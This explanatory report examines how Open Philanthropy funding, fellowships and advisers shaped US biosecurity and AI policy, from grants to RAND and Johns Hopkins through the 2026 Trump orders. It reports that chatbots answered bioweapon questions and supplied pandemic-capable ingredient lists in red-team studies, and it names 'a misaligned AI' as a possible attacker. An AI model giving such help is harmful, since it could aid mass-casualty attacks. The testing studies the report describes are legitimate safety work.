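Physical defences are much less useful against the smaller attacks that most security agencies focus on. A stockpile of respirators does not help commuters who breathe in anthrax before anyone detects it, and ordinary particle filters do not stop chemical vapours. An agency that mainly fears these attacks has good reason to spend its money on stopping attackers before they strike.

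## How far effective altruism has shaped the government agenda

Open Philanthropy, whose biosecurity programme aims to stockpile respirators, also pays many of the experts who advise governments on biological weapons. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Critics think the money has led Washington to adopt more of the movement's fears, while defenders reply that officials worried about biological weapons long before effective altruism had a name. It is fairly easy to find out who received money and who worked where, but much harder to establish whether any official would otherwise have decided differently.

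### Grants to biosecurity organisations

In January 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological attacks. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes this as the funder's largest biosecurity grant to date. Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records another $19.9 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy added $10 million in 2023. Its smaller grants for young researchers include $1.9 million for a master's and PhD programme and nearly $470,000 for early-career scholars.

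Open Philanthropy gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) $6 million for its biosecurity programme in October 2017, according to the funder's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. It gave NTI $8 million more in 2020, followed by smaller grants that May and in 2021. In 2023 it gave another $7.8 million, partly for safeguards on gene synthesis. Its grants to SecureBio include $1.4 million for research on dangerous biotechnology, $3.4 million for a project to spot new pathogens, and $4 million in general support.

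The table adds up the biosecurity grants that the funder lists for six organisations.

| Recipient | What it does | Total listed |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Research, training and policy advice | $48.2 million |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Work on treaties and DNA safeguards | $25.5 million |
| SecureBio | AI tests and early detection | $9.4 million |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Security policy research and fellowships | $6.7 million |
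| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy advice on extreme risks | $5.1 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Recommendations to the US government | $4.6 million |

Together the grants come to about $99 million. The true figure is higher, because this total leaves out a July 2018 grant to NTI that Open Philanthropy mentions.

RAND and CSET received large sums too. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article from October 2023, reports that RAND received $10 million for biosecurity and $5.5 million for AI risks in spring 2023. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both sums. CSET received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, though most of its work is not about biology.

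Some of the funder's biosecurity money, such as the $2.3 million and $1 million it gave two companies for work on antiviral drugs, has nothing to do with influencing governments. But the policy grants are large enough to affect how outsiders should read expert opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post article, relies on the Council on Strategic Risks and RAND for some of its analysis. It discloses the Post's partnership with OpenAI, but not that the two organisations share a funder. If five organisations with the same funder agree that a risk is serious, that is weaker evidence than agreement among five with separate funders. It is still some evidence, because a funder can choose organisations that already agree with it without changing anyone's mind.

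### Fellowships and job moves

Jason Matheny worked for Oxford University and later ran IARPA, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He then founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and took over RAND in July 2022. In 2023, he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Politico calls him a "luminary" of effective altruism, but he was already a senior intelligence official before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so his career does not fit the idea of a movement of outsiders working its way into the security agencies.

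While at the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university under a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow outside experts. Critics called this a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He is best known for limits on selling advanced chips to China, so his case is weak evidence of the movement's influence on biological weapons policy.

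Jaime Yassif moved from Open Philanthropy to NTI, one of its grantees. Open Philanthropy's page on its $6 million grant to NTI lists her as its programme officer for biosecurity. NTI later announced that she was joining as a senior fellow to run projects paid for by a new $1.9 million grant, which a different Open Philanthropy employee had investigated. Such moves are common in small fields, where few people know the subject well, but they mean that the people judging an organisation's work may be former or future colleagues of its staff.

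The most disputed arrangement is the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Open Philanthropy incubated it and provided almost $3 million for the first group of fellows, in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for three of the senators most closely involved in new AI legislation. Others had worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but Horizon listed many of the placements on its website.

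Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Politico that it pursues no particular policy and does not select people for their views on AI. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but would not require them to share any particular worldview.

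Nobody has published evidence that a fellow changed a biosecurity law. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with his work on a biotechnology commission. Zwetsloot thought Congress needed such fellows mainly because it employed too few experts. If he is right, the movement gained influence partly by supplying experts whom Congress could have hired with its own money.

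### Tests and policies that governments adopted

Government testers use at least one biology test that the movement helped to pay for. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it supported LAB-Bench, which testers use to look for biological risks in AI models before release, and counts it among the benchmarks that national AI safety institutes have adopted. It also paid for courses whose students now include staff at UK AISI. The funder wrote this to attract other donors, so it had a reason to emphasise its successes. An agency can also use LAB-Bench without accepting effective altruists' beliefs about extinction.

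RAND's work on Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, is a more direct case. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made in testimony to Congress six weeks before Biden signed it. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND.

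Cruz, who fiercely opposed the order, combined these claims with accusations about censorship and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND's spokesperson said at the time that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. Both statements can be true if Matheny's staff made the recommendations.

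The part of the order about biology is harder to attribute to RAND. Sella Nevo runs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and received money from Open Philanthropy. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he said that neither he nor the center had known about the order, although he thought their work might have indirectly influenced some of it.

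The order also promoted DNA synthesis screening, which effective altruists strongly support but did not invent. Large DNA synthesis companies had agreed on a way to screen customers' orders two years before effective altruism got its name. The movement later paid NTI and others to improve screening and campaign for it. That may have hastened binding rules, but the movement did not have to persuade governments to accept an unfamiliar idea.

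### Casagrande's test tubes

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande took a box of a dozen test tubes into a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients, recommended by an AI chatbot, that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had used Gryphon's study of laboratory accidents in their 2017 calculation. Gryphon had been working for AI developers since February 2023, and Anthropic was the first to approach it.

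Kevin Esvelt seems to have prepared the box. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance) reports that he asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) says the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude, and claims the demonstration confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction.

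The box was good evidence that a chatbot could give an expert accurate advice and that the ingredients were available, but it could not show what a beginner would do with them. Esvelt is a leading genetic engineer, so he knew what to ask and could tell whether the answers made sense. Nobody at the briefing assembled anything, and nobody checked whether a search engine would have produced the same list.

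Casagrande was more careful in a statement to the Senate that December, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). His team had asked AI models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times, because a chatbot can give a different answer every time. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes.

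Answers that are only sometimes accurate are much more useful to an expert than to a novice, who may not know which ones to reject. Casagrande accepted that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to measure how much AI would help an attacker. He expected the next year's models to make fewer mistakes, because earlier versions of the same models had done significantly worse on his questions.

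He also described a small RAND study, done with Gryphon, in which teams planned an attack on paper. He said the teams with an LLM planned the operational side significantly better, but not the scientific side. This appears to be the study RAND published in 2024, which found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Senators who read only his statement would have had a more worrying impression of the evidence than RAND's final report supports.

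Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* claims that the briefing alarmed White House officials. Six months later, Biden signed the order that told Homeland Security to assess AI's effect on these weapons and that set up new rules for DNA screening. The test tubes had not shown how the risk with AI compared with the risk without it, and CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that it was still unclear how experts would make that comparison.

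American intelligence agencies had already warned about novel biological weapons in February 2023, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressman Brad Wenstrup Moderates Panel Discussion at the Ronald Reagan Institute* (2024), so the box may not have led to the order. Suppose the order had an 80% chance of covering biology without the briefing and a 90% chance with it (both numbers are invented). Given that it did cover biology, the chance that the briefing made the difference would be only one in nine.

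The briefing's connection to effective altruism is also indirect. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy funds SecureBio, which builds on Esvelt's ideas. But Casagrande had been a weapons inspector, and officials connected his warning to concerns they already had. In *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall* (2024), Biden's homeland security adviser asked her audience to imagine what a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do with modern biotechnology.

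### Politico's critics and the replies

Several biosecurity researchers told Politico in late 2023 that the effective altruism movement had too much power. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, one called its arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Two others said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks. Another complained that people had skipped the research into whether there is any risk.

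This last complaint was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone had tested the risk. It is weaker now that Active Site and others have run controlled trials. Filippa Lentzos and her colleagues made a related complaint about exaggerated headlines in a 2024 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article.

The critics also worry that researchers are afraid to speak openly. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had investigated Open Philanthropy's network. Bordelon said that the funder often sets few conditions on its grants beyond the subject, but that it gives so much money that it is hard to find people willing to criticise its priorities on the record. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. Self-censorship is difficult to measure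 because people who keep quiet leave no record. However, several critics asked Politico for anonymity because they feared losing money, which suggests that the fear was real even if the funder would never have punished them.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, made the most specific on-the-record accusation. She said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins center, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win more Open Philanthropy grants.

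The center replied that its work on large biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never paid it to work on existential risks. This does not fully answer Connell's complaint about an emphasis on catastrophic risks. A catastrophe can be enormous without threatening humanity's survival, and Open Philanthropy's titles for its main grants to the center include the words "Global Catastrophic Risks". The center could also have given such risks more attention once a donor was paying for the work, even if it had already studied them for years.

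RAND's spokesperson said strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Nevo thought Politico's reporting sounded conspiratorial, since advising policymakers is RAND's ordinary job. He also pointed out that effective altruists had for years been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said people had called its pandemic work speculative until COVID-19 arrived. He argued that data will always be scarce on catastrophes that have not happened yet.

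Berger is right that nobody can wait for data on extinction, so a funder that works on such risks has to rely on judgement. Coefficient Giving's critics mainly complain that one donor's judgement counts for too much. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. It wrote in its 2025 appeal that AI safety funding was concentrated in itself and its main backer, and that other donors could correct their blind spots.

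Government biodefence is decades older than effective altruism, so effective altruists did not create the government's interest in biological weapons. They may still have changed which biological threats get the most attention.

### American policy since 2025

The second Trump administration's record shows that effective altruism does not control American biosecurity policy. The administration revoked Biden's AI order, removed everyone from the White House pandemic office and closed a health security unit at the National Security Council, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The pandemic office came back only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. The Council on Strategic Risks found that biodefence spending across several departments peaked in 2024, fell slightly in the administration's first year and faced further proposed cuts.

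Some of Trump's advisers were openly hostile to effective altruism. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, who advised him on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on "propaganda money", much of it from effective altruists. The White House also removed CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, which suggests that a connection that had helped people under Biden could now count against them.

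The AI order of June 2026 also left out the movement's main biological concern. Its voluntary review of new models covered hacking but not biology, as the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* pointed out (mattsbiodefense, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, writes that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump in May to drop a stricter version. If so, a few powerful people in the industry had more influence on the order than all the movement's grantees.

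DNA screening, however, survived the change of government. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan proposed that everyone with federal research money should buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says this had been one of the center's main recommendations. The center, which had received $48 million from Open Philanthropy, therefore got a policy it had asked for from a hostile administration, but officials may already have wanted it because they were seeking tougher rules on laboratories.

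The July 2026 policy on high-risk research is a clearer case of people reaching similar conclusions for different reasons. It partly addresses Esvelt's old complaint about dangerous research, but the Trump administration acted largely because it believes COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The administration did not need effective altruism to reach that view, and most of the arguments effective altruists make would still apply if the view were wrong.

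Officials' renewed interest in AI and biology during 2026 had other causes, including alarm about AI models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had already invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defence in July 2025. When Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to press the White House on DNA synthesis, he supported his case with the open letter that AI executives had signed in June (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

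The movement seems to have had the most influence when its sympathisers worked in government and when it offered a practical policy that others already favoured. Its spending did not protect the White House's biosecurity staff or get biology included in Trump's testing order. The AI companies now have their own access to officials, but effective altruists helped to shape some of those companies, so the companies' influence is hard to separate completely from the movement's.

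### The two agendas compared

Some security writers, including Nabi (2026) in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argue that the US government still confuses pandemics with biological weapons. The two problems overlap only when a weapon is contagious. The table shows how effective altruists and security agencies usually differ, although some people, such as Matheny, have belonged to both groups.

| | Effective altruists | Security agencies |
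|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mainly pandemics that could kill billions of people or end humanity | Anything from one assassination to an attack on a city |
| Main actor | Anyone who gains the ability, including states, lone individuals and perhaps a misaligned AI | Known states, terrorist groups and lone offenders |
| Treatment of probability | Estimate small chances and multiply them by enormous losses | Judge likelihood and confidence, often in words or broad bands, and usually leave out remote extremes |
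| Openness | Publish estimates and arguments, but want to restrict dangerous biological information | Keep most evidence secret and publish brief conclusions |
| Time horizon | Decades or a century, with the whole future at stake | Usually one to five years |
| Preferred remedy | Slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and prepare masks, clean air and early detection | Watch suspects, control materials, deter states and prepare emergency services |

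Effective altruists and national security agencies agree more about what to do next than the table might suggest. Both want to check DNA orders and test AI models before release. CSIS, a mainstream security think tank, wants CAISI to test biological design tools as well as chatbots. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, told a Cipher Brief conference that she was "very concerned" about people using jailbroken or open-source AI to design biological weapons. MI5 has begun to discuss alignment, which few security services would have mentioned in public a few years ago.

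The agreement is easiest to maintain when a proposal is narrow. Pannu (2025), who works at the Johns Hopkins center, told a House subcommittee that AI could greatly benefit medicine and that the government should prevent a "narrow set" of biological risks. An effective altruist and a counter-terrorism officer could both support that, but they would probably rank different risks first.
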